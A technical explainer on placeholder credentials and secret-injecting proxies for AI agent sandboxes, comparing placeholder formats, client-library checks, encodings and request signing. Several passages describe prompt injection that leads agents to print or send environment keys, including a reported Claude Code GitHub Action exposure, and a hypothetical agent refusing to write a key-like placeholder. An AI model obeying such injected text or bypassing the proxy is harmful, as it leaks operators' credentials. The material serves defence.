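# Placeholder Tokens That Stand In for Real Secrets in AI Agents

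## What a placeholder is and how it becomes a real credential

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a shell command or calling a web service, and ordinary software carries them out. Most web services require a credential, such as an API key, access token or password, with every call. The real secret is the credential that the service accepts. A placeholder is any value that the operator gives the agent in place of the real secret. The agent's tools store the placeholder and put it into requests as if it were real. All of the agent's requests should pass through a proxy, a separate program that the agent doesn't control. The proxy puts the real secret into each request before forwarding it.

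The operator or the maker of the proxy chooses the placeholder's format. It can be a readable name, a random string shaped like a real key, or the real secret in encrypted form. The format affects which client libraries accept the placeholder, how reliably the proxy can find it in a request, and what happens when it turns up somewhere the proxy does not cover.

### A real token within the agent's reach

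A coding agent that works on a GitHub repository usually gets access through an environment variable, a named value that a process receives when it starts and passes to the programs it launches. GitHub's command-line tool and many libraries read the token from a variable called `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Any other program the agent runs can read it too, including a newly installed package, and a one-word command prints the whole environment. The token is also a bearer credential, so anyone who has it can use it without further proof of identity. A copy works from any machine until the token expires or its owner revokes it.

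The agent also reads text that strangers wrote, such as bug reports, web pages and comments on a proposed code change. A language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should work on from instructions it should follow, so an attacker can hide instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection. A bug report might ask the agent to include its environment variables in its answer "for debugging", or to send them to some address. The agent can already read the variables and post comments, so the attack needs no other access. Agenta's *API Keys Are Hidden from Agent Sandboxes* says that an injection that persuaded an agent in Agenta's product to print its environment used to reveal the customer's key.

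Microsoft (2026) found that text planted on GitHub could lead Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action to expose the API key in its environment. The developers had anticipated this kind of theft and protected the agent's shell commands, but the key was still in the environment, and another of the agent's tools ran outside that protection and could read it. Anthropic has since closed the gap. Techzine reported a related attack by the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, in which an API key and a `GITHUB_TOKEN` ended up in a public comment.

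OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that a secrets manager protects long-lived credentials at rest, but that injecting a stored secret into the environment still exposes it to code the agent generates.

### One request, from the variable to the reply

Daytona, which provides sandboxes (isolated machines where agents can run code), documents a small test of the whole process. The operator stores a GitHub token with Daytona and names `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive it. Daytona encrypts the token and generates a placeholder of the form `dtn_secret_<random_string>`. When the operator creates a sandbox and assigns this secret to `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the variable receives the placeholder.

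Inside the sandbox, the agent runs an ordinary command that asks GitHub which user the token belongs to. The shell reads `GITHUB_TOKEN`, finds the placeholder and builds an `Authorization` header around it. No program on this side of the boundary needs to know that the value is a stand-in. The request then reaches the proxy, which looks for known placeholders in the headers and compares the destination with the list of hosts for that secret. Both match, so the proxy exchanges one string for the other:

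```
Leaving the sandbox:  Authorization: Bearer dtn_secret_<random_string>
Arriving at GitHub:   Authorization: Bearer ghp_<rest of the real token>
```

GitHub receives a normal request with a valid token and returns status 200. If the placeholder had arrived unchanged, GitHub would have returned 401, its code for a failed login, so Daytona's *Secrets* recommends checking the status code to confirm that the swap took place. The proxy also searches the reply and replaces any copy of the real token with the placeholder before the sandbox receives it. This can confuse developers, because a debugging service that repeats the request back to its sender will always show the placeholder, even when the swap worked.

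The proxy must be able to read encrypted traffic, which is possible if the sandbox trusts a certificate authority that the proxy controls, as in Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*. The proxy must also limit each secret to named hosts. Otherwise, an attacker could use an injected instruction to send a request to their server, and the proxy would deliver the real token there.

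With both in place, the attack from the previous section yields very little. If the agent prints its environment, it prints `dtn_secret_` followed by random characters. If it sends that string to an unlisted host, Daytona's proxy passes it along unchanged, and the recipient gets a value that GitHub rejects. Other designs block such a request, including Gondolin, Earendil Works' software for running agents in small virtual machines.

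### Proxies that overwrite and proxies that replace

Daytona's proxy searches the request for the placeholder, but many proxies don't. Much of the confusion about placeholder design comes from treating these two kinds of proxy as the same.

Docker offers both in its sandboxes for coding agents. For services with built-in support, such as GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic, the operator stores the key on the host machine, and the variable in the sandbox holds a fixed text such as `proxy-managed`. When a request goes out to `api.github.com`, the proxy recognises the domain, looks up the GitHub credential and writes the credential header itself, replacing whatever the agent put there. According to Docker's *Credentials*, the text in the variable serves only to give client libraries something non-empty to read. It is a fixed dummy value, so the operator could change it to any other text that the client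 accepts and the request would still succeed.

Some overwriting proxies need no key or placeholder in the sandbox. LangSmith, a platform from LangChain, lets an operator write a rule that adds an `Authorization` header to every call to `api.openai.com`, or a GitHub token to calls on certain paths of `api.github.com`. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, argues that an agent needs the effect of a credential but doesn't need to possess it. However, a client library may still refuse to start without a key, in which case the sandbox needs a dummy value.

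As an alternative, Docker recommends a custom secret when a program checks the key's format at start-up or when the key must be sent in the body of a request. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the operator binds a secret to one or more hosts and a variable name, and the variable receives a generated placeholder such as `sbx-cs-<rand>`. When a request to one of those hosts contains the placeholder, the proxy replaces it with the real value.

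Varlock, a tool for managing secrets in software projects, and OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, also work this way. A replacing proxy uses the placeholder's text to select the secret, so one sandbox can use two GitHub tokens with different permissions under two placeholders. An overwriting proxy has to tell the tokens apart by destination or path. It also supplies the credential to any program in the sandbox that calls the right host, even one that never read the variable, while a replacing proxy supplies it only to a program that sends the right placeholder.

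The drawback of a replacing proxy is that it has to search the right parts of a request. The parts where it may make the swap are called substitution locations, and they differ widely between products. Daytona covers only the headers of encrypted requests. NVIDIA's *Providers* lists header values, query parameters and segments of the URL path, plus request bodies and WebSocket text messages (WebSocket is a protocol for long-lived two-way connections) if the operator enables them for a given endpoint. Cookies are not covered. Both products also handle HTTP Basic authentication, in which the client encodes a user name and password together before sending them. The proxy decodes the pair, makes the swap and encodes it again.

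According to Docker's guide, the placeholder is replaced wherever it appears in the request, but the command reference, Docker's *sbx secret set-custom*, mentions only request headers. An operator who needs a key in the request body should test that case before relying on it.

### Origin and spread

The practice predates its use with agents. Toews (2023), in *Tokenized Tokens*, described Tokenizer, a proxy that the hosting company Fly.io built because its main web application held too many credentials for other companies' services. Fly.io worried that a software flaw would let an intruder into the application, so the application stored each credential in a form that only the proxy could decrypt and sent its requests through the proxy. *Tokenized Tokens* compares this to the way payment processors substitute tokens for card numbers. Fly.io's engineers also saw the need to limit which hosts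 the proxy could contact, since an intruder in control of the application could otherwise point the proxy at his own server.

Agents have the same problem in a worse form, because an attacker can influence them without exploiting a software flaw. In *Sprites + Tokenizer*, a user of Fly.io's forum recounted that the programmer Simon Willison had described the proxy in Deno Sandbox, a product for running AI-generated code, and had then learned from a reader that Fly.io already had a tool that used the same pattern. The forum user wanted to run a coding agent in one of Fly.io's newer sandboxes and asked how to put Tokenizer in front of it.

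By late 2026 the largest companies in the field document some version of the technique. OpenAI's *Shell* describes a hosted shell, which lets a model run commands on a machine that OpenAI provides. The model and its commands receive a name such as `$API_KEY`, and a separate component applies the real value for approved domains only. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced a public beta of variables whose real values the system attaches at the network boundary, and listed the Notion and Sentry command-line tools among those that work with the feature.

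Deno puts a placeholder in the variable and replaces it with the real secret in requests to listed hosts. Novita, another sandbox provider, follows nearly the same steps as Daytona and uses a similar placeholder, which begins with `novita_secret_`. E2B keeps a reference to the secret in the sandbox's network settings and injects the value into matching requests. Companies that build on these providers get the feature too. Agenta, for example, turned it on by default for agents that run on Daytona.

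Vendors often label the feature "experimental" or "optional". Docker reserves the right to change the format of its custom placeholders without notice. OpenClaw, an agent program, leaves its secret-swapping proxy off by default, and Nous Research had connected its proxy to only one of the several environments its agent can run in. Vendor documentation describes what customers can switch on but gives no count of the agents that still run with a real key in the environment, and there are probably a great many.

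### The forms a placeholder takes, and how to compare them

A named reference contains the name of the secret it stands for. In dvergr, a Clojure project for running agents, a program that requests the Brave search key receives `@@secret:BRAVE_API_KEY@@`. Anyone who reads a log can see which secret this refers to, and the proxy can look up the secret by name.

A format-preserving surrogate has the same prefix, length and kinds of characters as a real key but is unrelated to its value. Varlock's *Credential proxy* uses `sk_test_00000000000000000000000000` for the payment company Stripe, whose keys can begin with `sk_test_`. The zeros are enough to make it look like a key, but a product that manages many secrets would use random characters instead, so that each surrogate is different.

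A sealed secret is the real secret, encrypted to the proxy's public key so that its holder can pass it on but not read it. Tokenizer is the standard example. In its README, which Ecosyste.ms' *Tokenizer* reproduces, the client encrypts a Stripe token together with the permitted host, `api.stripe.com`, and sends the result in a `Proxy-Tokenizer` header. The proxy decrypts it and writes the ordinary `Authorization` header. This last step resembles what an overwriting proxy does, but Tokenizer takes the secret from what the client sent, so the placeholder's text matters as much as it does with a proxy that replaces placeholders.

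Many current products use a placeholder that is between a name and a surrogate. It consists of the vendor's own prefix, such as Daytona's `dtn_secret_`, Docker's `sbx-cs-` or Gondolin's `GONDOLIN_SECRET_`, followed by a random string. It is as hard to guess as a good surrogate, but it does not look like a key for the service the real key is for.

These forms differ on four criteria. One is compatibility, which means that every program that handles the placeholder before the proxy does will accept it. Some libraries run a client-side format check on the key before they send anything, and Varlock warns that its generic placeholder can fail such a check.

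A collision happens when the proxy finds a false match. Two secrets may share a placeholder, or the placeholder may appear in a request for an innocent reason, as when an agent sends a colleague a message explaining how the placeholder works. The risk grows with the number of places where the proxy substitutes secrets, because a message body holds far more arbitrary text than an `Authorization` header.

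A program may be able to guess a placeholder it never received. Anyone who knows the pattern can easily guess `@@secret:BRAVE_API_KEY@@`, which is harmless if the proxy separately checks who may use the secret but dangerous if it treats the string itself as permission. PyPI's *sproxy (secure proxy)* instead gives each session a random handle that stops working when the session ends.

The last criterion is use outside the proxy, where the placeholder reaches a service directly or the proxy cannot match it to a secret that the caller may use with that service. In the second case, called an unresolved placeholder, OpenShell's proxy fails closed, meaning it rejects the request, while Daytona's proxy forwards the request to any host that is not on the secret's list.

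An overwriting proxy ignores the placeholder's text, so collisions and guessing don't matter. The main remaining concern is compatibility.

### What no placeholder prevents

A placeholder keeps the agent from reading the key but not from using it. Suppose an attacker injects text that leads the agent to delete a GitHub branch or copy private code into a public repository. The agent sends a request to `api.github.com` with the correct placeholder, and the proxy attaches the real token because both the placeholder and the host pass its checks. The dvergr project calls this remaining risk "use-not-read". The attacker can act only through the agent while it runs and cannot take the token to use elsewhere, but that is enough to carry out a single destructive action.

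The policy around the credential limits this kind of harm. Microsoft advises operators to give each token the fewest permissions that the task requires. A proxy can also examine the request before it attaches the credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy for Git, the version-control system, that checks, for example, whether the agent is pushing only to the session's branch before adding the GitHub token. Restricting which hosts the agent can reach is less precise. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the proxy's list, and GitHub, which almost every coding agent needs, lets strangers publish and read text.

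A permitted service might also return the key in its reply. Daytona and Varlock search replies for the key, which catches simple cases. Varlock describes its search as an extra precaution and says it skips compressed replies and those larger than 2 MB, and misses truncated or re-encoded copies of the key. Ordinary APIs rarely repeat credentials, so the practical advice is to keep debugging and echo services off the list of permitted hosts for any important secret.

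Simple substitution doesn't work for some credentials. With certain Amazon and Google cloud keys, the client library uses the key to compute a signature and sends only the signature, so the request contains no placeholder for the proxy to replace. In these cases, Agenta leaves the real keys in the sandbox and tells its customers that it does. For Amazon keys, NVIDIA has the proxy compute the signature.

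The arrangement also works only if the agent cannot reach the place where the real secret is stored. Varlock's proxy runs by default on the same machine and under the same user account as the agent, and its developers acknowledge that a determined agent could start a process that the proxy does not monitor and fetch the secret from its source. They recommend a sandbox, a container or a virtual machine as the actual boundary.

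## What a placeholder must survive before it reaches the proxy

The request in Daytona's test succeeded partly because the shell copied the token into a header and sent it without examining it. Other programs inspect a key, re-encode it or calculate with it, and sometimes the language model retypes it. The placeholder must get through these steps in a form the proxy can still recognise. To work out what a placeholder for a particular credential must look like, an operator can trace the value through the client library, the request the library builds, and any point where the model reads or writes it.

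### What the client library checks

A client library, which vendors often call an SDK (software development kit), is ready-made code for calling one service. Many libraries check the key's format when a program starts, mostly to catch a missing variable or a key pasted into the wrong field. This client-side format check runs inside the sandbox, so if the placeholder fails it, the library raises an error or stops, and no request reaches the proxy. Plain HTTP tools such as `curl` don't check the key's format.

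The weakest test is whether a value exists. Without one, a login library typically raises `ValueError: client_secret is required`, according to *Client library patterns for Agent Proxy* from Aembit, which makes a proxy that supplies credentials to other software. Any non-empty string that satisfies the library will do, for example `dummy-value-12345`. Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, exits with code 41 when it finds no way to log in. AWF, GitHub's firewall for agents, avoids this by setting `GEMINI_API_KEY` to `gemini-api-key-placeholder-for-credential-isolation`. That text looks nothing like a Google key, but it passes Gemini CLI's start-up check, according to AWF's *API Proxy Sidecar*. AWF's proxy then discards the client's credential headers and writes its own.

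A stricter library checks that the key starts with a known prefix, which many services use so that people and scanning tools can recognise their keys. Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* gives the OpenAI and Stripe libraries as typical cases, with the prefixes `sk-` and `sk_`. Developers add and drop these checks between releases, so an operator should read the source of the installed version or test it with a placeholder.

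Some clients also check a token's length and characters. Stripe's command-line tool requires at least 12 characters, at least three parts separated by underscores, and `sk` or `rk` as the first part. Docker's `proxy-managed` is long enough but has no underscore, so the tool would reject it. The Python library aiogram, which many Telegram bots use, splits the token at the first colon and requires digits before it, because real Telegram tokens start with the bot's numeric ID. It would reject `openshell:resolve:env:TELEGRAM_BOT_TOKEN` because the part before the first colon is `openshell`.

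A checksum is harder to satisfy by accident. It is a short value computed from the rest of the key that lets software detect a mistyped or invented key without contacting the service. GitHub's classic tokens end in six characters that encode a checksum, which GitHub added mainly to help scanners that search code for leaked tokens. Ordinary GitHub clients send a token without checking the checksum. Client libraries check cryptocurrency keys more often. Bitcoin wallets export private keys in a text format with a built-in checksum, and wallet libraries refuse a key whose checksum is wrong.

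The strictest libraries parse the credential. A JSON Web Token (JWT) consists of three encoded parts separated by dots, and the first two contain readable data such as the token's expiry time. To find out when to renew the token, a client has to decode it. PyJWT, a common Python library for this, raises the error "Not enough segments" if the dots are missing. Older versions of Supabase's Python client checked the database key against a pattern for JWTs and rejected anything else as an invalid API key. Private keys face an even stricter check, because a cryptography library has to load the key as a mathematical object. A random string of the right length will fail, so the operator needs a genuine private key that doesn't grant access to anything.

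Some libraries accept an unusual token but behave differently because of it, which is harder to notice than a rejection. GitHub's JavaScript library, Octokit, sends `Authorization: bearer` if the token has three dot-separated parts, as a JWT does, and `Authorization: token` otherwise. GitHub accepts a JWT only after the word `Bearer`. If the placeholder for a JWT has no dots, Octokit sends `token`, and GitHub refuses the request even though the proxy swaps in the real JWT correctly.

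A tool can also check the credential over the network, possibly with a host that the proxy does not cover. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool normally performs a login exchange with GitHub. When the operator supplies a Copilot API key, AWF switches the tool to an offline mode that skips the exchange.

### How OpenShell's placeholder failed with Slack

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running the OpenClaw agent inside OpenShell, lets people talk to the agent through chat services. At first it put the bot tokens into the sandbox as plain environment variables. The bug report *Discord, Slack, and Telegram bot tokens bypass OpenShell provider system* proposed storing the tokens with OpenShell instead, so that each variable would hold a named reference. According to the report, this should work for Slack without changes to OpenShell, because the sandbox's network policy for Slack already let the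 proxy decrypt requests and rewrite their headers.

The proposal was sound at the network level, and Telegram worked with named references in place, but Slack did not. NVIDIA's testers described the failure in spring 2026 in NemoClaw's *[All platforms] Slack channel silently skipped*. The variable and OpenClaw's configuration file both contained `openshell:resolve:env:SLACK_BOT_TOKEN`, and OpenShell had a valid token ready to substitute. However, Slack's bot tokens begin with `xoxb-`, and the testers concluded that Slack's library had looked for that prefix and rejected the placeholder. OpenClaw then skipped the Slack channel without reporting an error or logging any attempt to start Slack or connect to it.

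OpenShell's proxy is designed to reject a request that contains an unresolved placeholder, but no such request reached it. The testers' agent started normally but ignored Slack.

NemoClaw uses Slack's Socket Mode, in which the bot opens a WebSocket and receives messages over it. According to NVIDIA's *Messaging Channels*, this mode requires an app-level token in addition to the bot token. The app-level token begins with `xapp-`, and a named reference fails a test for that prefix in the same way.

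The testers may have blamed the wrong program for the check. `WebClient` is the main class in Slack's JavaScript library. Its reference page, *Class*, lists the token as optional and notes only that tokens "usually start with" certain prefixes. In *Add better support for App Level Tokens*, a discussion among the library's developers, one participant wrote that `WebClient` tries to use whatever token it receives. He also advised against making the library depend on prefixes, since Slack had changed its user and channel ID prefixes before. The check could therefore be in another Slack package or in OpenClaw's own code, and the missing log lines fit either explanation.

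The testers' list of Slack variables in the sandbox includes `SLACK_BOT_TOKEN` but no variable for the app-level token. Socket Mode could not have connected without that token, even if the bot token had been real. The prefix check is still a plausible cause, but the published evidence doesn't rule out other causes.

The uncertainty is a reason for operators to test the program they actually run, not just the service in general. Vercel, a hosting company, publishes sample code for a Slack bot that only requires `SLACK_BOT_TOKEN` to have at least one character. The named reference would pass that check but fail in another Slack program that looks for `xoxb-`.

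The proxy's log helps distinguish a failed client-side check from a failed swap. After a failed check, the log contains no request to the service. If the client sent the placeholder and the proxy didn't replace it, the log contains the request, which the service has usually answered with a 401.

NemoClaw's testers suggested an option to give the real token to libraries that check it, which would have removed the protection for Slack. OpenShell's developers also worked on placeholders that resemble Slack tokens, which the section on random values covers. By June 2026, NVIDIA's *What's the best way to let an operator chat* (2026) listed Slack among the services that work through placeholders.

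### How the client encodes and places the value

A placeholder that passes the library's checks still has to reach the proxy in a form that the proxy can find. A proxy that overwrites the credential header can ignore this problem. A proxy that searches for the placeholder has to know where the client puts the value and what the client does to it first. OpenShell and Varlock handle the common cases differently:

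| Where the client puts the value | What the proxy receives | OpenShell | Varlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header, unchanged | The placeholder | Replaces it | Replaces it by default |
| Header, HTTP Basic | User name and placeholder, encoded together | Decodes, replaces, encodes again | Writes the header itself if a rule asks for it |
| Query string | The placeholder, perhaps with encoded punctuation | Replaces it | Replaces it if a rule names the query |
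| URL path | The placeholder, perhaps joined to other text | Replaces it | Replaces it if a rule names the path |
| Form or JSON field | The placeholder inside the body | Replaces it if the endpoint allows it | Replaces it if a rule names the field |
| WebSocket text message | The placeholder inside a message | Replaces it if the endpoint allows it | Not among its listed targets |
| Signature | No placeholder | Signs for Amazon's services | Signs for several schemes |

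HTTP Basic authentication hides the placeholder most thoroughly. The client joins the user name and password with a colon and encodes the result in base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters. The encoded form of the password depends on where it falls within those groups of three, which varies with the length of the user name. With the user name `a` and the password `dummy`, the client sends `YTpkdW1teQ==`. With the user name `ab`, it sends `YWI6ZHVtbXk=`. Neither string contains `dummy`, and the proxy can't search for one encoded form of it either.

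Git uses Basic authentication when it connects over HTTPS. If an agent puts a token in a repository's URL, Git removes it from the URL and sends it in an encoded header. An operator who looks only at the agent's command would expect to find the placeholder in the URL.

OpenShell solves this by decoding the pair, as described in the previous section. Varlock lets the operator specify which stored secret is the user name and which is the password, and its proxy builds the header from the real values instead of searching inside it. For this one scheme, Varlock's proxy is therefore an overwriting proxy. Varlock also has to watch for the encoded form in replies, since anyone can decode base64 and recover the secret.

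URL-encoding changes only some characters. In a query string or web form, libraries replace punctuation that has a special meaning with a percent sign and a code. This turns `openshell:resolve:env:API_KEY` into `openshell%3Aresolve%3Aenv%3AAPI_KEY`, and dvergr's `@@secret:BRAVE_API_KEY@@` into `%40%40secret%3ABRAVE_API_KEY%40%40`. A proxy that looks for the original text will miss both unless it decodes the field first. Letters, digits, hyphens, underscores, full stops and tildes don't need encoding, so a placeholder made only of these, such as Daytona's `dtn_secret_` followed by letters and digits, usually arrives unchanged. If the real secret contains a plus sign, the proxy has to encode it when inserting the secret into a form, or the service will read the plus sign as a space.

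Telegram puts the token in the URL path, directly after the word `bot`. NemoClaw's testers recorded a sandbox request with the path `/botopenshell:resolve:env:TELEGRAM_BOT_TOKEN/getMe`. No separator marks the start of the placeholder, so the proxy has to recognise it in the middle of a path segment and work out where it ends. OpenShell did so, and Telegram returned status 200. A proxy that compares whole path segments would have found no match. A slash or question mark in the real value would also change the address of the request, and Varlock refuses the request in that case.

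Some services expect the secret in the request body. The most common case is OAuth, a standard for granting programs limited access. The client sends a long-lived secret to a login server, often in a form field called `client_secret`, and receives a temporary access token. Varlock can restrict placeholder replacement to that field, and it rejects a body that it can't parse. Aembit intercepts the same exchange and replaces the placeholder.

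In Aembit's example, the client then receives a valid access token, which the application uses for later calls. The placeholder protects the client secret, but the application's memory now holds a real bearer credential. An agent that can read that memory, or a file where the library caches the token, can copy it. To prevent this, the proxy would also have to replace the token in the response with a second placeholder and restore the real token in later requests. An operator testing an OAuth library should therefore check its responses as well as its requests.

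A WebSocket connection begins as an HTTP request and then carries a stream of messages. Slack's Socket Mode needs its app-level token only for an ordinary HTTPS call that opens the connection, so a proxy that handles headers is enough. Discord bots send their token in one of the first messages after the connection opens. The WebSocket standard requires clients to scramble each message with a random mask, so the placeholder isn't visible in the stream even after the proxy decrypts it. To replace the placeholder, the proxy has to interpret the WebSocket protocol, which OpenShell can do for text messages but not binary ones. If the placeholder gets through unchanged, Discord closes the connection with code 4004, its code for failed authentication.

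The proxy can swap a placeholder only if it can read the traffic. NVIDIA states that OpenShell makes no swap if a policy tells it not to decrypt a connection, or if the program uses a protocol other than HTTP. Database connections usually use such protocols. Aembit covers them by handling the database's own login, so a Python program can connect to PostgreSQL with `placeholder-username` and `placeholder-password`.

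### Requests signed with the secret

Some clients, as the previous section noted, send only a signature computed with the secret. The service, which has its own copy of the secret, repeats the calculation and compares the results. The usual method is HMAC, a keyed hash function, and the details differ from one service to another. A typical scheme is:

```
signature = HMAC(secret, timestamp + method + path + body)
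```

A client that holds a placeholder computes `HMAC(placeholder, …)` instead of `HMAC(secret, …)`. The result doesn't contain the placeholder's text, and HMAC can't be reversed, so the proxy can't convert the wrong signature into the right one. It has to compute the signature again from the request, using the real secret. Varlock names the cryptocurrency exchanges Coinbase and Kraken as services that work this way, along with many APIs that sign the body of each request.

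The operator writes a Varlock rule that describes the signing scheme, including which parts of the request the signature covers, their order, and the header that carries the result. The proxy makes any ordinary substitutions before it signs, so the signature matches the bytes that the service receives. It overwrites the signature and timestamp that the client sent. Many of these services also use a key ID, which identifies the account and is sent with the request, so the proxy replaces its placeholder in the normal way. The placeholder for the signing secret should never appear in a request, so Varlock blocks any request that contains it.

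Amazon's signing scheme, SigV4, is similar but has more parts. The client library signs the request with placeholder keys and produces a header that includes the target region and service. Varlock's plugin reads these from the header, removes the useless signature and signs again with the real keys, so the operator doesn't have to configure every region and service. This only works if the library doesn't fail before it produces the header.

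Large uploads can complicate re-signing. SigV4 signatures normally cover a hash of the request body, so the proxy may have to read a whole file before sending the first byte. For uploads to S3, Amazon's storage service, Aembit doesn't support every signing method by default and advises customers to set the library to "Unsigned Payload", which leaves the body out of the signature.

When the proxy signs, the placeholder only has to keep the library running until it has built the request, but its format can still matter. Coinbase Prime, a trading service for institutions, issues its signing secrets in base64, and a client has to decode the secret before using it. Varlock's generic placeholders begin with `vlk_placeholder_`, and standard base64 has no underscore, so a strict decoder would raise an error before the library built a request for the proxy to sign. The same applies to services whose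 clients sign with a private key, because the library has to load the key first.

### When the model reads or writes the placeholder

In most sessions the model writes only the variable's name, such as `$GITHUB_TOKEN`, and never sees the placeholder. If the model prints its environment or opens a configuration file, it does see the placeholder, and some models then paste it into a command or a new file. According to Varlock, agents routinely quote their own variables into the conversation, which the agent program sends to the model provider with every call.

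A placeholder's length matters more when a language model handles it than when a program does. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word or word fragment is one token, so a readable name takes few tokens. A random string contains few familiar fragments, so it breaks into pieces of one to three characters. Each model family divides text differently, so the token counts below are estimates that assume 1.5 to 2 characters per token for random text.

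| Placeholder | Characters | Tokens, roughly | Chance of a perfect copy if each token has a 0.1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| `openshell:resolve:env:SLACK_BOT_TOKEN` | 37 | 12 | 98.8% |
| Format-preserving surrogate | 40 | 25 | 97.5% |
| Sealed secret | 330 | 200 | 82% |

The last column shows how errors add up. If a model miscopies each token with probability *e*, and the mistakes are independent, it copies *n* tokens perfectly with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 0.1% rate is an illustrative assumption, and a good current model may do much better. At 0.01%, the sealed secret would arrive intact 98% of the time. Real errors probably aren't independent. They are more likely in long runs of the same character, such as the zeros in Varlock's example Stripe placeholder, where the model has to reproduce the right number of them.

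Direct measurements of how often models miscopy placeholders are hard to find, and the companies that make credential proxies don't seem to have published figures for their own. Tests of long-context models often require the model to return a random identifier hidden among many others, so the results combine errors in finding the string with errors in copying it. They also provide little evidence about strings of several hundred characters.

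An operator can test how reliably a particular model copies a placeholder. The operator puts the placeholder in the output of an early command, gives the agent some unrelated work, then asks it to write the value into a request and compares the result with the original character by character. It takes many runs to establish a low error rate. Even if 300 runs produce no error, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

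A wrong character affects the three kinds of placeholder differently. A model that misspells `SLACK_BOT_TOKEN` has a good chance of noticing, because the name means something and appears elsewhere in the session. It can't notice one wrong character in a random surrogate, so the proxy receives a string that matches none of its secrets. If the surrogate has a distinctive prefix that is still intact, the proxy may recognise the string as a damaged placeholder. Without such a prefix, the string looks like any other text and may go straight to the service. A sealed secret normally fails completely, because the encryption detects changes and the proxy can't decrypt an altered value.

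Even a model that copies accurately can pass on a damaged placeholder, because agent programs commonly shorten long command output before showing it to the model, and some mask strings that look like keys. The model may then see and copy only the beginning and end of a sealed secret, or a row of asterisks in place of a surrogate. Instructing the agent to use the variable's name and never its value avoids both problems and most copying errors.

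The model could also misinterpret a placeholder. A value such as `openshell:resolve:env:SLACK_BOT_TOKEN` looks like an unfilled template. An agent trying to explain a failed login might decide that the key is missing, ask the user for a real one, or "repair" the configuration file. The user might then paste the real secret into the conversation, which the placeholder was meant to prevent. If the placeholder is instead a surrogate that looks like a real `sk-` key, the model might decline to write it into a file or interrupt its work to warn the user about a leak, because developers train models to be careful with credentials.

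Both reactions are plausible, but documented cases are hard to find, and neither appears in the bug reports and product documentation on Slack, OpenShell, Varlock, AWF or Aembit. The NemoClaw failure isn't evidence of either, because ordinary code, not the model, made the decision there. A sentence in the agent's instructions can reduce the risk by explaining that the variables contain stand-ins, that the proxy supplies the real values, and that a failed login is no reason to ask the user for a key.

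## Named references

A named reference such as `openshell:resolve:env:SLACK_BOT_TOKEN` is in effect a template for the proxy to fill in. Its text doesn't depend on the secret's value, so the operator can publish the naming convention and replace the secret without modifying the agent.

OpenShell stores the name in the environment variable, where the agent's programs read it. microsandbox, which runs agent code in small virtual machines, does the same and sets `OPENAI_API_KEY` to `$MSB_OPENAI_API_KEY`. BoxLite, a similar product, uses the placeholder `<BOXLITE_SECRET:openai>`.

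E2B keeps the secret's name out of the agent's programs. The operator writes a network rule for a host such as `api.stripe.com` and builds the credential header with the helper function `Secret.fill('stripe_api_key')`. According to E2B's *Injecting secrets into requests*, the function returns a marker that refers to the stored secret, and the marker stays in the sandbox's network configuration until the proxy replaces it with the secret outside the sandbox. Blaxel, another sandbox provider, uses `{{SECRET:stripe-key}}` in its routing rules for the same purpose.

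### A grammar the proxy can parse

A proxy that searches requests for references has to find each one inside other text and decide exactly which characters belong to it. Each reference therefore needs a distinctive opening, a name made from a fixed set of characters, and a clear end.

A placeholder should start with a string that ordinary data almost never contains. agentkernel, a sandbox program written in Rust, starts its placeholders with `AGENTKERNEL_PLACEHOLDER_`. According to a comment in its source code, this prefix is easy to search for and never collides with real values. The double braces in sproxy's `{{GITHUB_TOKEN}}` are less distinctive, because many template languages also use them for variables. An agent that edits web templates will often send text such as `{{title}}`, and the braces alone don't distinguish a page title from a misspelled secret name. Blaxel's `SECRET:` label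 makes this confusion less likely.

OpenShell takes its alphabet from the usual rule for environment variable names, `[A-Za-z_][A-Za-z0-9_]*`, which allows a letter or underscore followed by any number of letters, digits and underscores. None of these characters has a special meaning in a URL, a header or a JSON string.

E2B secret names can contain 1 to 128 letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. E2B converts names to lower case, so `My-Key` and `my-key` can't be two different secrets, and it reserves the prefix `sec_` for identifiers it generates. Its library also rejects names that contain braces. E2B uses the form `${e2b.sandboxId}` for related placeholders, so the likely reason is that a brace in a name could end the placeholder early.

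OpenClaw keeps the source, provider and identifier in separate fields of a configuration entry, so it doesn't have to find where a reference ends, and identifiers can contain colons and slashes. It limits identifiers to 256 characters. It also rejects `..` between slashes, because in a file path that would point to the parent directory.

The fixed alphabet is what lets OpenShell find the end of a reference in Telegram's URL path, shown here with spaces between its parts:

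```
/bot   openshell:resolve:env:   TELEGRAM_BOT_TOKEN   /sendMessage
```

The proxy finds the opening, then reads until it reaches a character that isn't allowed in a name. Here that character is the slash, so the name is `TELEGRAM_BOT_TOKEN`. The proxy replaces the opening and the name with the real token and leaves `/bot` and `/sendMessage` unchanged. OpenShell's draft design for placeholders in other formats excludes URL paths because an arbitrary string has no grammar that marks where it ends.

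Even this grammar fails if the character after a reference could be part of the name. If a service used the path `/bot<token>_test/sendMessage`, the proxy would read `_test` as part of the name and look for a secret called `TELEGRAM_BOT_TOKEN_test`. A closing mark, such as the `>` in BoxLite's references, prevents this. However, clients have to encode angle brackets in a URL, and BoxLite doesn't replace references in paths. A tilde or full stop would work better, since neither needs encoding and neither can appear in an environment variable name.

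Punctuation can also mean something to programs that handle the reference before the proxy does:

| Reference | Where the name ends | Software that can misread it |
|---|---|---|
| `openshell:resolve:env:API_KEY` | At the first character that isn't a letter, digit or underscore | A program that splits a login at the first colon, if the reference is the user name |
| `$MSB_OPENAI_API_KEY` | No closing mark | A shell, which replaces a dollar sign and a name with a variable's value |
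| `<BOXLITE_SECRET:openai>` | At `>` | A shell, which treats unquoted angle brackets as instructions to read or write files |
| `{{GITHUB_TOKEN}}` | At `}}` | A template engine, which fills in double braces |

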